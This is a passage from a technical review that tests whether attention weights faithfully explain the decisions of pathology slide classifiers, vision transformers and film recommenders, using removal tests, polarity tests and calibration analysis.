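This is evidence that heatmaps don't help laypeople anticipate an image classifier's mistakes. The experiment provides no evidence about attention weights, since VGG-16 has none and other researchers propose two of the five methods, LIME and LRP, as replacements for attention. It also didn't test faithfulness, because it measured how well people predict the classifier's performance.

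*Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification* (2025) reports faithfulness scores for several slide classifiers, one of which uses attention pooling. However, these scores come from Grad-CAM maps of ten patches, so they don't show whether the pooling weights are faithful.

### Removing patches from tissue slides

In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of pooling weights in binary image classifiers. They used four tasks: detecting metastases in lymph nodes (the CAMELYON16 dataset, 400 slides), distinguishing two types of lung cancer (1,041 slides), detecting human papillomavirus (HPV) infection in head and neck tumours (433 slides), and detecting a TP53 gene mutation in lung tumours (529 slides). Each slide had about 10,000 patches on average.

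For each correctly classified slide, Hense and colleagues removed patches from most to least important and recorded the probability of the predicted class. They scored each ranking by the area under the resulting curve. The area is close to 0 if removing the first few patches brings the probability close to 0, and 1 if the probability stays at 1 until the end, so a lower area means a better ranking.

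They tested two classifiers. One pools patches by attention, as in the method of Ilse and colleagues. The other, TransMIL, is a small transformer whose patches exchange information before the class token produces the decision. For the transformer, they computed attention by rollout. The table compares attention with a random order, with LRP, and with a method that shows the classifier one patch at a time and uses its output as that patch's importance:

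| Classifier and task | Random | Attention | Single patch | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, metastases | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Pooling, lung cancer type | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Pooling, HPV | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Pooling, TP53 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Transformer, metastases | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Transformer, lung cancer type | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
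| Transformer, HPV | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Transformer, TP53 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

LRP gave the best ranking every time. With the pooling classifier, attention improved on the random order by 0.29 for metastases and 0.28 for lung cancer type, but it was almost useless for HPV, where the improvement was 0.03. Hense and colleagues conclude that attention was a faithful explanation only in the simple task of detecting metastases. Their results support a milder conclusion, because attention did practically as well for lung cancer type.

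The single-patch results support the theory. The logit for one patch alone is its input score $s_i$, and with the pooling classifier, ranking by this score beat ranking by attention weight on all four tasks, by a wide margin on three. The input score, which heatmaps leave out, was therefore more informative than the attention weight. In the transformer, where a patch's effect also depends on the other patches, the single-patch method did worse than attention on TP53.

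Removal tests are more trustworthy on slides than on text. Slides vary greatly in size, so a slide missing a few thousand patches is a less unusual input for a classifier than a sentence missing words. But redundancy is a bigger problem on slides, because a tumour can cover thousands of patches. *ReaMIL* (2026) points out that highly attended patches may be redundant or partly spurious, that they may not be enough to reproduce the prediction, and that the rest of the slide may be enough without them. It therefore adds a component that selects a small set of patches and is rewarded during training when those patches preserve the prediction and the discarded ones don't.

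*CAR-MIL* also removed patches in order of attention. With an ordinary pooling classifier, confidence did not fall steadily, and at some stages it rose. At those stages, the classifier was more confident without patches that the heatmap had marked as important.

### Agreement with marked tumour regions

Most papers on slide classifiers compare the heatmap with the areas that a pathologist marked as tumour, instead of removing parts of the image. The CAMELYON16 dataset includes such markings. CAR-MIL ranks the patches by attention and measures how consistently tumour patches come before normal ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The ordinary pooling classifier scored 93.2 and TransMIL only 28.2. Yet TransMIL was better at classifying slides, with a 99.9% chance of ranking a random slide with metastases above a random slide without them, compared with 98.7% for the pooling classifier.

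In the patch-removal test by Hense and colleagues, attention did about equally well for these two types of classifier on the same dataset (0.65 and 0.63). The classifiers therefore differed greatly in agreement with pathologists but hardly at all in how well attention predicted the effect of removing patches. This comparison is rough because the two papers used separately trained models and different patch encoders.

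Agreement with a marked region shows only that a heatmap is plausible, and the classifier's decision may depend on something else. Suppose that most slides with tumours came from a laboratory that uses a darker stain, and that the output layer has learned to respond to dark staining. In one such slide, the tumour patches get 90% of the attention and the normal patches 10%, but all of them are equally dark and have an input score of 2. The heatmap matches the tumour perfectly, yet the logit is 2 both before and after the whole tumour is deleted.

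The opposite can also happen. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) trained a small network to find the fewest pixels that preserve an image classifier's decision. For one photo of a dog, those pixels included the leash, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate leashes with dogs. If explanations are scored by how closely they match an outline of the dog, one that includes the leash scores worse than one that leaves it out, even though it is more faithful.

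Albuquerque and Yüce (2024), in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, avoided this problem by altering patches, or removing patches with particular features, so that the change correlated with the slide's label. They then trained classifiers on the altered slides, which let them measure both how strongly a classifier relied on the planted feature and whether its attention map highlighted it. The maps generally highlighted the relevant regions, but their reliability varied with the type and number of planted features. This is better evidence than agreement with a pathologist, because the experimenters know what the classifier could have learned and can check that it did.

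Attention weights can also mislead on slides without any tumour. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) drew attention heatmaps for parts of five CAMELYON16 slides and found strong highlights in every tumour-free one. Most of those highlights disappeared when it derived a tumour probability for each patch instead. They appear because the weights have to sum to 1 even if there is nothing to find, as with the hospital summaries without signs of diabetes.

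The way researchers draw heatmaps makes this worse. DTFD-MIL rescales the weights within each slide, as Ilse and colleagues did. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020) converts them to percentiles. With percentiles, the top tenth of the patches gets the hottest colours whether those patches have 90% of the attention or barely more than 10%, so a healthy slide can look as alarming as a diseased one.

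Pathologists reviewed the heatmaps in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), which presents them as qualitative evidence only. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review with recommendations, makes a stronger claim for attention, listing as a strength that it highlights "decision-driving patches". The review advises developers to check the maps against regions marked by experts and to test whether they stay stable across scanners, stains and hospitals, but none of these checks can establish that the patches drive the decision. For LRP, the review does recommend tests that change the input.

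Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that researchers use slide heatmaps to check models and to look for new signs of disease in tissue, but have barely investigated whether the heatmaps are valid. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) object in *Symb-xMIL* that a heatmap shows which regions were influential but not how the classifier combined them. They instead measure how closely the classifier's behaviour follows rules that a person can read.

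*Additive MIL* instead changes the classifier's architecture so that each region's contribution to the output can be computed exactly. But such a model can't easily represent combinations of patches. In an artificial task by Hense and colleagues in which the label depended on pairs of patches, the additive model ranked positive cases above negative ones 77% of the time, compared with 88% for ordinary attention pooling. A pooling classifier with a linear output doesn't need the new architecture, because $a_i s_i$ already gives the exact contributions.

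### The polarity test

Attention weights don't show whether an input counts for or against a class. Hense and colleagues measured the consequences with sets of handwritten digits, where they knew which digits should count for or against each class. In one binary task, the digits 4, 6 and 8 were positive, 5, 7 and 9 were negative, and a set belonged to class 1 if it contained more distinct positive digits than distinct negative ones. The pooling classifier learned this almost perfectly. The researchers then scored each explanation by how well it ranked supporting digits highest and opposing digits lowest. Attention scored 0.45, random numbers 0.42 and LRP 0.91.

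A classifier that has to compare two sides needs to attend to both, so an opposing digit should get a large weight, and this result doesn't show that the weights were wrong. CAR-MIL tested attention on a task where a set is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. Attention scored 0.77 for finding the supporting digits alone, against 0.54 for random weights, but only 0.62 when the score also covered identifying the opposing ones.

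To address this, CAR-MIL trains a second set of attention weights that uses the same patch vectors and output layer as the first. Training keeps the second set of attention scores close to the first but pushes its prediction away from the correct class, so that attention shifts to patches that are evidence against the decision. With both attention maps, the combined score for the two sides rose from 0.62 to 0.85.

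On one real slide, TransMIL wrongly classified a head and neck tumour as free of HPV. The LRP map showed evidence of infection along the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside, which explains the mistake and shows a pathologist which part of the tissue to check. The attention map did not distinguish the two areas.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced a general test of polarity. For each example, they remove the input $i$ whose explanation weight $e_i$ has the largest absolute value. The resulting drop in confidence, $\Delta C$, is the comprehensiveness of that single input. If $e_i$ is positive, confidence should fall, which makes $\Delta C$ positive. The example counts as a violation if $e_i$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so every rise in confidence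 is a violation, as it would be for the word "but" in "overlong but superb".

Liu and colleagues removed inputs in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention to zero and masking them) and averaged the results. They applied the test to text classifiers and to models that answer questions about images. The text classifiers and two of the image models had a simple attention mechanism. The other two image models, VisualBERT and LXMERT, were transformers. The average violation rates were:

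| Explanation | Simple attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 43.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | not applicable | 21.2% |

In the transformers, the most attended input had the wrong polarity almost as often as a random one. The rates also varied by task, and gradients reduced them on each of the three tasks that Liu and colleagues examined more closely:

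| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Both the sign and the size of the gradient help. The size can reduce violations without adding negative weights, because it changes which input ranks highest.

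None of the image tasks was binary. The two datasets of questions about images have 3,130 and 1,842 possible answers. Among the text tasks, Yelp has five classes and AG News has four. The only binary task was also a text task, deciding whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing, and Liu and colleagues show its violation rates in charts. Binary image classifiers might have quite different rates. With thousands of possible answers, removing a region that supports both the predicted answer and a rival can raise the predicted answer's probability just by weakening the rival.

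The test also ignores the size of the change. If removing an input barely affects the output, the sign of $\Delta C$ is close to random, so such inputs would produce a violation rate near 50%. The 45.4% rate for transformers means that a user who takes the top input as a reason *for* the answer will often be wrong, but not that nearly half of the highlighted inputs counted strongly against the answer.

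Other tests can miss polarity errors completely. For LXMERT, sufficiency scores were about the same whether examples passed or failed the polarity test. Liu and colleagues noticed that the second-largest weight usually had the right polarity, so any measure that covers many inputs at once hides an error in the polarity of the largest.

### Deletion and insertion in vision transformers

A deletion test on an image removes pixels or regions from most to least important and plots the classifier's confidence or accuracy, as in the patch-removal test on slides. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the most important pixels first. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly.

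Liu and colleagues also ran a deletion test on their two image transformers. They masked up to 90% of the inputs and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The area was 0.581 for a random order, 0.477 for attention in the last layer, 0.533 for rollout and 0.451 for the best method, which multiplied attention by its gradient across all layers. Attention weights ranked the inputs clearly better than chance and nearly as well as the best method, although they were hardly better than chance at polarity. The gap between attention and the best method was much larger on comprehensiveness. Removing the most attended inputs lowered confidence by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.318 for the best method and 0.028 for random inputs.

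The results also depend on how removing the background affects the classifier. Suhail and colleagues blacked out all but about 5% of the pixels in a photo of a dog, and the classifier's confidence in the correct breed rose from 0.26 to 0.53. They attribute the rise to the loss of irrelevant background. This example is a favourable case because their method searches for pixels that preserve the decision, but it shows that a confidence curve needn't fall as an image loses its content.

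### Background patches and register tokens

The attention maps of many large vision transformers have bright spots in places that contain almost nothing, such as sky or a blank wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues explained these spots in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). A small share of the patches, mostly ones that closely resemble their neighbours, develop unusually long vectors in the middle of the network. These vectors contain less information than usual about the patch itself and more about the whole image. The network appears to use these redundant patches to store information for its calculations, which other vectors retrieve by attending to them.

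Registers give the network a separate place for this. Like the class token, they are extra vectors that the network processes together with the patches but that don't correspond to any part of the image. The output layer ignores them. When Darcet and colleagues trained transformers with registers, the long vectors disappeared from the background patches and the attention maps became much smoother.

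The high weight on the patch of sky may have been correct. If the class token read information about the whole image from that patch's vector, the weight correctly showed where the layer got its information, and the only mistake was to assume that the vector described the sky. The same problem arose with the LSTM that moved the decisive number to another position. Registers make the map look more sensible but don't solve this problem, because some of the attention now goes to the registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image, and a heatmap of the patches leaves it out. A cleaner map is more plausible, but a removal test is needed to find out whether it is also more faithful.

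### Training the map to match the object

If a map doesn't match the object that the classifier is supposed to recognise, developers can train the classifier to produce one that does. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *CAMAL* with segmentation masks, which mark the object's pixels. They call the result improved attention, but the maps are Grad-CAM maps. Even for vision transformers, they apply Grad-CAM to the patch vectors, arranged in a grid, and don't use the attention weights.

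During training, they compute the average brightness of the map inside the mask, $\alpha$, and outside it, $\beta$, and add the difference to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha)$$

A map that averages 0.7 on the object and 0.2 elsewhere lowers the loss by 0.5 when λ is 1, the value they used. Training therefore rewards maps that cover the whole object and nothing else.

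Hundal and colleagues trained six networks, three of them convolutional and the others wholly or partly transformers, on three datasets: breast ultrasound images (normal, benign or malignant), 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 102 kinds of flowers. None of these tasks is binary. They measured overlap as the area that the map and the mask share, as a percentage of the area that either of them covers. The results for a standard vision transformer were:

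| Dataset | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, CAMAL | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 4.2% | 44.0% | 70.3% | 82.3% |
| Pets | 7.9% | 79.9% | 86.6% | 84.0% |
| Flowers | 5.6% | 80.8% | 88.6% | 93.8% |

They then tested faithfulness by deletion and insertion, averaging the results over all networks and datasets. Compared with ordinary training, CAMAL reduced the area under the deletion curve by 13.6% and increased the area under the insertion curve by 6.4%. The paper's summary reports a larger improvement, over 35%, but this is relative to training that takes its target regions from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Those regions were often incomplete or in the wrong place, and training on them seems to have produced less faithful maps than ordinary training.

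The overlap for the vision transformer increased about tenfold on every dataset, but the average gain in faithfulness over ordinary training was modest. Similarly, on slides, closer agreement with the marked tumours did not make attention noticeably better at predicting the effect of removing patches.

Even the modest gain has two possible explanations, because the maps come from different classifiers. The map may have become more accurate, or the classifier may have come to depend more on the object, which would make its confidence drop faster under almost any deletion order that starts with the object's pixels. Testing both classifiers on images with random pixels deleted from within the object would help distinguish these explanations.

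Hundal and colleagues note that their loss works with other kinds of map, so a developer could apply it to the pooling weights of a slide classifier. That would move attention onto the marked tumours, but the classifier could still base its decision on the stain.

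## Tests on recommenders and the effect of overconfidence

A recommender can turn an attention weight directly into a reason it gives the user, such as suggesting a film because the user watched another one. Jain and Madhyastha tested whether such reasons become less reliable when the classifier is overconfident. They concluded that overconfidence does make the reasons less reliable, but the same results could occur because the logistic function flattens near 0 and 1.

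### How DeepICF reaches a yes or no

DeepICF predicts whether a user will interact with a target film by comparing it with every film in the user's history. In an invented example where each film's vector has two numbers, the target is a romance with the vector (2, 0.5). The user has watched another romance, (1.5, 0.2), and a documentary, (0.1, 2). Multiplying each watched film's vector by the target's, number by number, gives (3, 0.1) for the romance and (0.2, 1) for the documentary. With attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the pooled vector is (2.44, 0.28).

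This vector passes through several layers that replace negative numbers with zero. Xue and colleagues then add two constants to the result, one for the user and one for the target film, to account for active users and popular films. Suppose a single hidden unit subtracts the vector's second number from its first, giving 2.16, and the two constants add up to −1. The logit is then 1.16 and the probability 0.76, so the classifier outputs "will interact". Swapping the two attention weights changes the pooled vector to (0.76, 0.82). The hidden unit now outputs 0, so the logit falls to −1 and the probability to 0.27, which reverses the decision.

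Xue and colleagues offer a case study as evidence that the weights explain real predictions. For one user and a romantic drama, two other romantic dramas in the user's history got the most attention. Two documentaries and a drama about social enslavement got less. This pattern is plausible, but they didn't remove any of the films to see whether the prediction depended on them. The predicted probability was only 0.52, so a small change in the logit would have reversed the decision. The probability was also 0.52 for film #1525, the film in the "because you watched #1254" sentence.

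### Jain and Madhyastha's experiment

Jain and Madhyastha trained DeepICF on MovieLens-1M, a set of one million film ratings in which every user has rated at least 20 films. Any rating counted as an interaction. They replaced the single output with a softmax over two outputs, $z_1$ for "will interact" and $z_0$ for "will not". This is the same classifier in a different form, because

$$p = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_0)}}$$

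so the logit is simply the difference between the outputs.

The training data contained four films the user had not rated for every film the user had rated, and the test data contained 99. The classifier ranked the rated film in the top ten of these 100 test films in 70.4% of cases, close to the 70.8% that Xue and colleagues reported for their attention version.

For each test case, Jain and Madhyastha ran the permutation test from the text experiments, with 100 shuffles, and averaged the absolute change in probability. They focused mainly on false negatives, films that the user had watched but the classifier rejected. The more confident the classifier was in its wrong answer, the less the shuffling changed the probability. False positives showed a similar trend.

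They also drew reliability diagrams, with separate curves for positive and negative test cases, and judged the classifier to be overconfident, especially at high confidence. From both results, they concluded that attention explanations are less reliable when predictions are overconfident.

Finally, they retrained the classifier with a loss that gave the positive and negative classes equal total weight. Shuffling changed the retrained model's predictions considerably more. Jain and Madhyastha took this to mean that its attention weights were more reliable explanations.

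### Saturation

The logistic function would produce the same trend even if attention mattered equally in every case. Differentiating $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ gives

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2} = p(1-p)$$

The slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. The table shows what happens when a shuffle lowers the logit by exactly 1:

| Probability before | Slope | Probability after | Change |
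|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.595 | 0.205 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.768 | 0.132 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.973 | 0.017 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.997 | 0.002 |

The same change in the logit moves the probability about 14 times as much from 0.5 as from 0.99. By symmetry, the same holds for confident rejections, where the probability is near 0. A plot of shuffling's effect on the probability against confidence would therefore slope downwards even if every shuffle moved the logit by the same amount.

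Two effects can even rank in the opposite order when measured in probability rather than in logits. A shuffle that lowers the logit by 3 lowers a probability of 0.999 by 0.019, while one that lowers the logit by 0.1 lowers a probability of 0.5 by 0.025.

If the target film in the invented example is popular enough to raise its constant by 3, the logit is 4.16 and the probability is 0.98. Swapping the attention weights lowers the logit by 2.16, the same amount as for the less popular film, but the probability falls only to 0.88 and the decision does not change.

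Even a perfect explanation of a confident prediction would fail a test based on the change in probability. If one past film were the only reason for a recommendation, and removing it lowered the logit from 7 to 4, the probability would fall by only 0.017. Every method of explaining confident predictions would score poorly on this test, so a poor score isn't evidence against attention in particular. This is true even if explanations should be judged by their effect on the probability because that is what users and developers see.

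Redundancy, like saturation, can also explain why shuffling attention has little effect on a confident recommendation. A user who has watched 30 romances will probably get a confident recommendation for another, and shuffling attention among those similar films barely changes even the logit. In that case the weights really don't identify one decisive film, as with texts that repeat their evidence.

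### Confidence is not miscalibration

The slope $p(1-p)$ depends on the predicted probability, not on how often the classifier is right. Suppose two classifiers each make 100 predictions at 99% confidence, and one gets 99 right and the other 80. Only the second is overconfident, but a change of 1 in the logit changes both probabilities by the same amount. Jain and Madhyastha compared predictions with different levels of confidence. To connect attention with calibration, they would have had to compare groups like the two above, which have the same confidence but different accuracy.

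Their diagrams are also weak evidence that the classifier was overconfident. Calibration concerns all predictions made at a given confidence, and splitting them by the true answer can make a perfectly calibrated classifier look badly calibrated. For example, a calibrated classifier might give 1,000 films a probability of 0.1 and 20 films a probability of 0.9. The user would then have watched 100 of the first group and 18 of the second. The classifier is 90% confident in every prediction and right in 90% of them. But it accepts only 18 of the 118 films the user has watched, so its accuracy on positive cases is 15%, compared with 99.8% on negative cases. A curve for the positive cases alone would make this calibrated classifier look extremely overconfident.

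There is a better reason to expect miscalibration. Positive cases made up 20% of the training examples but only 1% of the test cases. If a classifier is calibrated for the training mix, and the films within each class are otherwise similar, the correct logit for the test mix is

$$z' = z + \ln\frac{1/99}{1/4} \approx z - 3.21$$

A stated probability of 0.99 should then be 0.80, and 0.9 should be 0.27, so the classifier would be very overconfident when it recommends a film. It would be *underconfident* when it rejects one, since a stated probability of 0.1 should be about 0.005. Jain and Madhyastha's main plot shows rejected films, so if their classifier was calibrated for its training data, shuffling had less and less effect where the classifier was underconfident overall.

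Changing the class proportions is known to cause miscalibration. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tests ensembles of decision trees, reports that a correction of this kind repairs the calibration of classifiers trained on a random subset of the negative cases. Temperature scaling couldn't make the same correction, because dividing the logit by a number leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged.

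Subtracting 3.21 from every logit changes neither the attention weights nor the differences between original and shuffled logits, but it does change the result of the permutation test. A shuffle that lowered the probability from 0.99 to 0.973 would now lower it from 0.80 to 0.595. The measured effect is 12 times larger, so by Jain and Madhyastha's standard the same attention weights have become a more reliable explanation.

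*gSASRec* (Petrov and Macdonald, 2023) traces overconfidence in recommenders to negative sampling. Because a catalogue can contain millions of items, developers train on all the positive interactions but only a small fraction of the negative ones, and the model learns to overestimate how likely an interaction is. One example is SASRec, a transformer recommender trained with one negative per positive. SASRec usually does worse than BERT4Rec, another transformer recommender, whose developers attributed its advantage to bidirectional attention. Petrov and Macdonald found that the two perform similarly when both are trained without negative sampling.

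Overconfidence can therefore arise from the choice of training data, independently of attention. Petrov and Macdonald's gSASRec has the same architecture as SASRec, but it is trained with more negative cases and a modified loss, which keep it from becoming overconfident. Shuffling the attention weights in both models and comparing predictions with the same output probability would test Jain and Madhyastha's claim much more directly.

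### Class weighting

The class-weighted model seems to be Jain and Madhyastha's strongest evidence, since they changed the training and the predictions became more sensitive to attention. But the weighting, which they present as a remedy for imbalance, probably made the probabilities less calibrated. The training mix has four negatives per positive, so balancing the classes counts each positive four times. Minimising this loss makes the predicted odds four times too high, which adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the logit. A film with a true probability of 0.2 in the training mix gets 0.5. Calibration on the test mix required lowering the logit instead.

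There is similar evidence from medicine. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, cites simulations in which oversampling the rarer class or undersampling the more common one made models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer class. It also cites a comparison in which uncorrected models were always at least as well calibrated as corrected ones. Weighting a positive case by four has much the same effect on the loss as including it four times. Jain and Madhyastha drew no reliability diagram for the class-weighted model, so they had no evidence that its calibration had improved.

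The shift in the logit could also explain the greater sensitivity. Adding 1.39 to the logit of a rejected film with a probability of 0.01 raises the probability to 0.039 and makes the slope of the sigmoid 3.8 times as steep. Shuffling would therefore seem to matter more for false negatives even if the attention weights and their effects on the logit stayed the same. For confident recommendations, the slope should flatten instead. At a probability of 0.9, the shift raises the probability to 0.97 and cuts the slope by about 70%. If class weighting made confident recommendations more sensitive too, the shift could not be the explanation.

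Comparing the two models at equal confidence would remove the difference in slope, but the shift moves films between confidence groups, so each group would contain different films in the two models. The cleanest comparison would measure the change in logit on the same films.

The weighted model was also a slightly worse recommender, ranking the right film in the top ten in 68.6% of cases, compared with 70.4% for the original. The gap is more than seven times the standard deviation of the original model's results over ten random seeds, though Jain and Madhyastha call the results similar. A less accurate recommender may be easier to disturb. In *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022), Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that explanations based on removing a user's past actions worked less well when the recommendations were more accurate, but they didn't test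 attention.

### Measuring in logits

Jain and Madhyastha could have separated the effect of attention from that of saturation by recording how much each shuffle changed the logit. If the changes were equally large at every level of confidence, saturation would explain the whole trend. If they still shrank as confidence rose, attention really would matter less in confident predictions, perhaps because of redundancy. The changes might also grow with confidence, since a confident prediction has a large logit that shuffling can reduce, and that would reverse the original conclusion.

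A result in logits still wouldn't show that miscalibration is the cause. To test that, an experimenter has to compare cases with the same confidence but different calibration. One way is to divide the films into groups, such as popular and obscure ones, and look for groups in which the classifier's confidence is the same but its accuracy differs. If shuffling changed the logit less in the overconfident groups, that would support the claim. Using histories of similar length would make the comparison fairer, since each film in a history of 500 gets less attention on average than one in a shorter history.

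The study's results are a reason to investigate calibration, but they don't show that poor calibration makes attention less reliable. Jain and Madhyastha tested one architecture on one dataset and didn't calculate an expected calibration error. They didn't try post-hoc recalibration, which, unlike class weighting, leaves the attention weights unchanged. They also didn't compare attention with any other explanation or remove a film from a user's history.

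### Removing films from a user's history

"Because you watched #1254" suggests that the recommendation would have been different without film #1254. Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, tested this kind of claim by looking for the smallest set of films in a user's history whose removal would put a different film at the top of the recommendations. For one user, the system recommended *The Silence of the Lambs*, and the explanation was that without *Contact* and *Fargo* it would have recommended *Donnie Brasco*.

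They used 452 users from a smaller MovieLens dataset and two recommenders, of which only Relational Collaborative Filtering (RCF) has attention weights. The simplest method added films to the set in order of attention until the model, with its parameters unchanged, preferred another film. A refined version skipped any film whose removal didn't narrow the gap between the top two recommendations.

The alternatives used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's parameters would change if one training example were missing. One alternative estimated how removing an example would change the recommended film's score. It, too, had a refined version that skipped unhelpful films. Tran and colleagues' own method, ACCENT, estimated how the removal would change the gap between the recommended film's score and that of each possible replacement.

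To check each explanation, they deleted the films from the training data, retrained the recommender and recorded whether the predicted replacement came out on top. The results for RCF, with replacements chosen from the original top five, were:

| Method | Successful explanations | Average number of films |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 73.0% | 9.4 |
| Attention, skipping unhelpful films | 77.0% | 3.6 |
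| Influence | 80.8% | 4.9 |
| Influence, skipping unhelpful films | 81.6% | 4.2 |
| ACCENT | 81.9% | 2.8 |

Tran and colleagues' heading for this finding, "Attention is not explanation", is too strong. Attention had the lowest success rates, but the best method beat the refined version by only five percentage points. The refined version also produced smaller sets than either basic influence method. Plain attention failed mostly because it included films that didn't help to displace the recommendation, and a simple check of each film's effect removed most of them. This fits the theory that attention weights lack information about direction. The tests didn't include a random order for comparison, so they don't show how much the weights contributed to the refined version's success.

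Retraining also put attention at a disadvantage. In such a system, a past film is both part of the user's history when the model makes a prediction and an example the model learned from. Attention weights describe only the first role, while influence functions estimate the second. The test does have one advantage over Jain and Madhyastha's, because it records which film ranks first and saturation can't hide a change in rank.

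In *CLEAR*, Nisimov, Rohekar and colleagues (2022) removed films from the model's input without retraining it. They used BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M and compared two ways of finding explanations from its attention. One used the weights directly, as Tran and colleagues had done. The other, CLEAR, added the recommended film to the user's history, took the attention matrix $A$ from the last layer and treated $AA^\top$ as a measure of how closely the films are related. It then used statistical tests to find which films are still related to the recommendation after accounting for the others. It removed these films from the history, first one at a time and then in larger sets, until the recommendation changed.

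CLEAR found the smaller set in about half of the users' histories, and the direct search did in only 8%. The direct search also had to run the recommender three times as often. Because CLEAR gets its information from the attention matrix, these results are evidence against reading the largest weights as the reasons for a recommendation, but not against attention as a source of information. Some of CLEAR's advantage may also come from trying small sets before larger ones. Nisimov and colleagues didn't compare either method with one that ignores attention.

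*Attention Is Not the Only Choice* (2024) tests a recommender that links users to products by paths through a network of earlier purchases and related items. It compares weighting these paths by attention with weighting them by how much a small disturbance changes the recommendation. On a dataset of car products from Amazon, removing paths chosen by the disturbance method lowered the score more than removing paths chosen by attention. However, the experiment started from paths that two versions of the disturbance method had both selected, which gave that method an advantage over attention.

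In *From Intrinsic to Counterfactual* (2021), Zhou, Wang and colleagues used attention to weight words from product reviews, then compared the highest-ranked words with those each user had commented on. Attention matched the users' comments better than counterfactual explanations did on three of five datasets and worse on the other two. These results concern plausibility, the match with what users care about, rather than faithfulness.

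### Recent benchmarks

The most relevant recent test is *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026). Its binary task was to predict whether a user would watch a short video for at least 18 seconds, based on the previous 100 or 1,000 videos. It also included a non-binary task, predicting the next film in MovieLens-1M.

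To avoid giving a classifier histories unlike any in its training, they trained each architecture twice. One copy trained on complete histories and supplied the explanations. The other trained with a random 5% of each history blanked out and only measured the effect of removing items. For each explanation, they sorted the items in a history by importance, divided them into about 20 groups and blanked out one group at a time. The score is the correlation between a group's average importance and the average probability after that group was blanked out. The ideal score is −1, because removing important items should leave a low probability. Random importance scores gave values near 0.

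They combined attention across layers by rollout, and compared it with attention multiplied by its gradient:

| Recommender | Explanation | 100 videos | 1,000 videos | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | Attention | +0.93 | +0.18 | −0.95 |
| Plain transformer | Attention × gradient | −0.83 | −0.31 | −0.99 |
| SASRec | Attention | +0.38 | +0.14 | −0.03 |
| SASRec | Attention × gradient | −0.95 | −0.98 | −0.90 |
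| BERT4Rec | Attention | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.94 |
| BERT4Rec | Attention × gradient | −0.88 | −0.92 | −0.96 |

For the plain transformer, attention was almost ideal on MovieLens but almost exactly backwards on the shorter video histories, where removing the most attended videos left the highest probabilities. Adding the gradient reversed this. With BERT4Rec, attention did fairly well on the same binary task. No single verdict on attention in recommenders fits these results, because attention's performance changed with both the data and the architecture.

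Pandey and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are the most faithful, but they tested Integrated Gradients on a convolutional network, not on these transformers. Attention multiplied by its gradient is therefore the fairer comparison, and it scored better in all nine cases.

Each correlation is computed from about 20 averages over the whole test set, so it doesn't show whether the top item was right for any particular user. It could also be close to −1 even if every group changed the probability by less than 0.01. Because the effects are measured in probabilities, confident predictions contribute little to the averages, as in Jain and Madhyastha's experiment. One model supplied the attention and another measured the effects, so a poor score may partly reflect differences between the two copies. But those differences can't be the main reason for attention's poor scores, because the gradient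 version did well under the same conditions.

Much of the same team then used explanations to shorten user histories. In *Explainability-Guided History Distillation for Efficient Sequential Recommendation*, Pandey, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept only the highest-ranked items and measured how well the recommender still predicted the user's next action. They scaled the results so that 1 equals performance with the full history, then averaged them over many history lengths. On average, attention did 11.8% worse than keeping the most recent items, while Integrated Gradients did 11.2% better.

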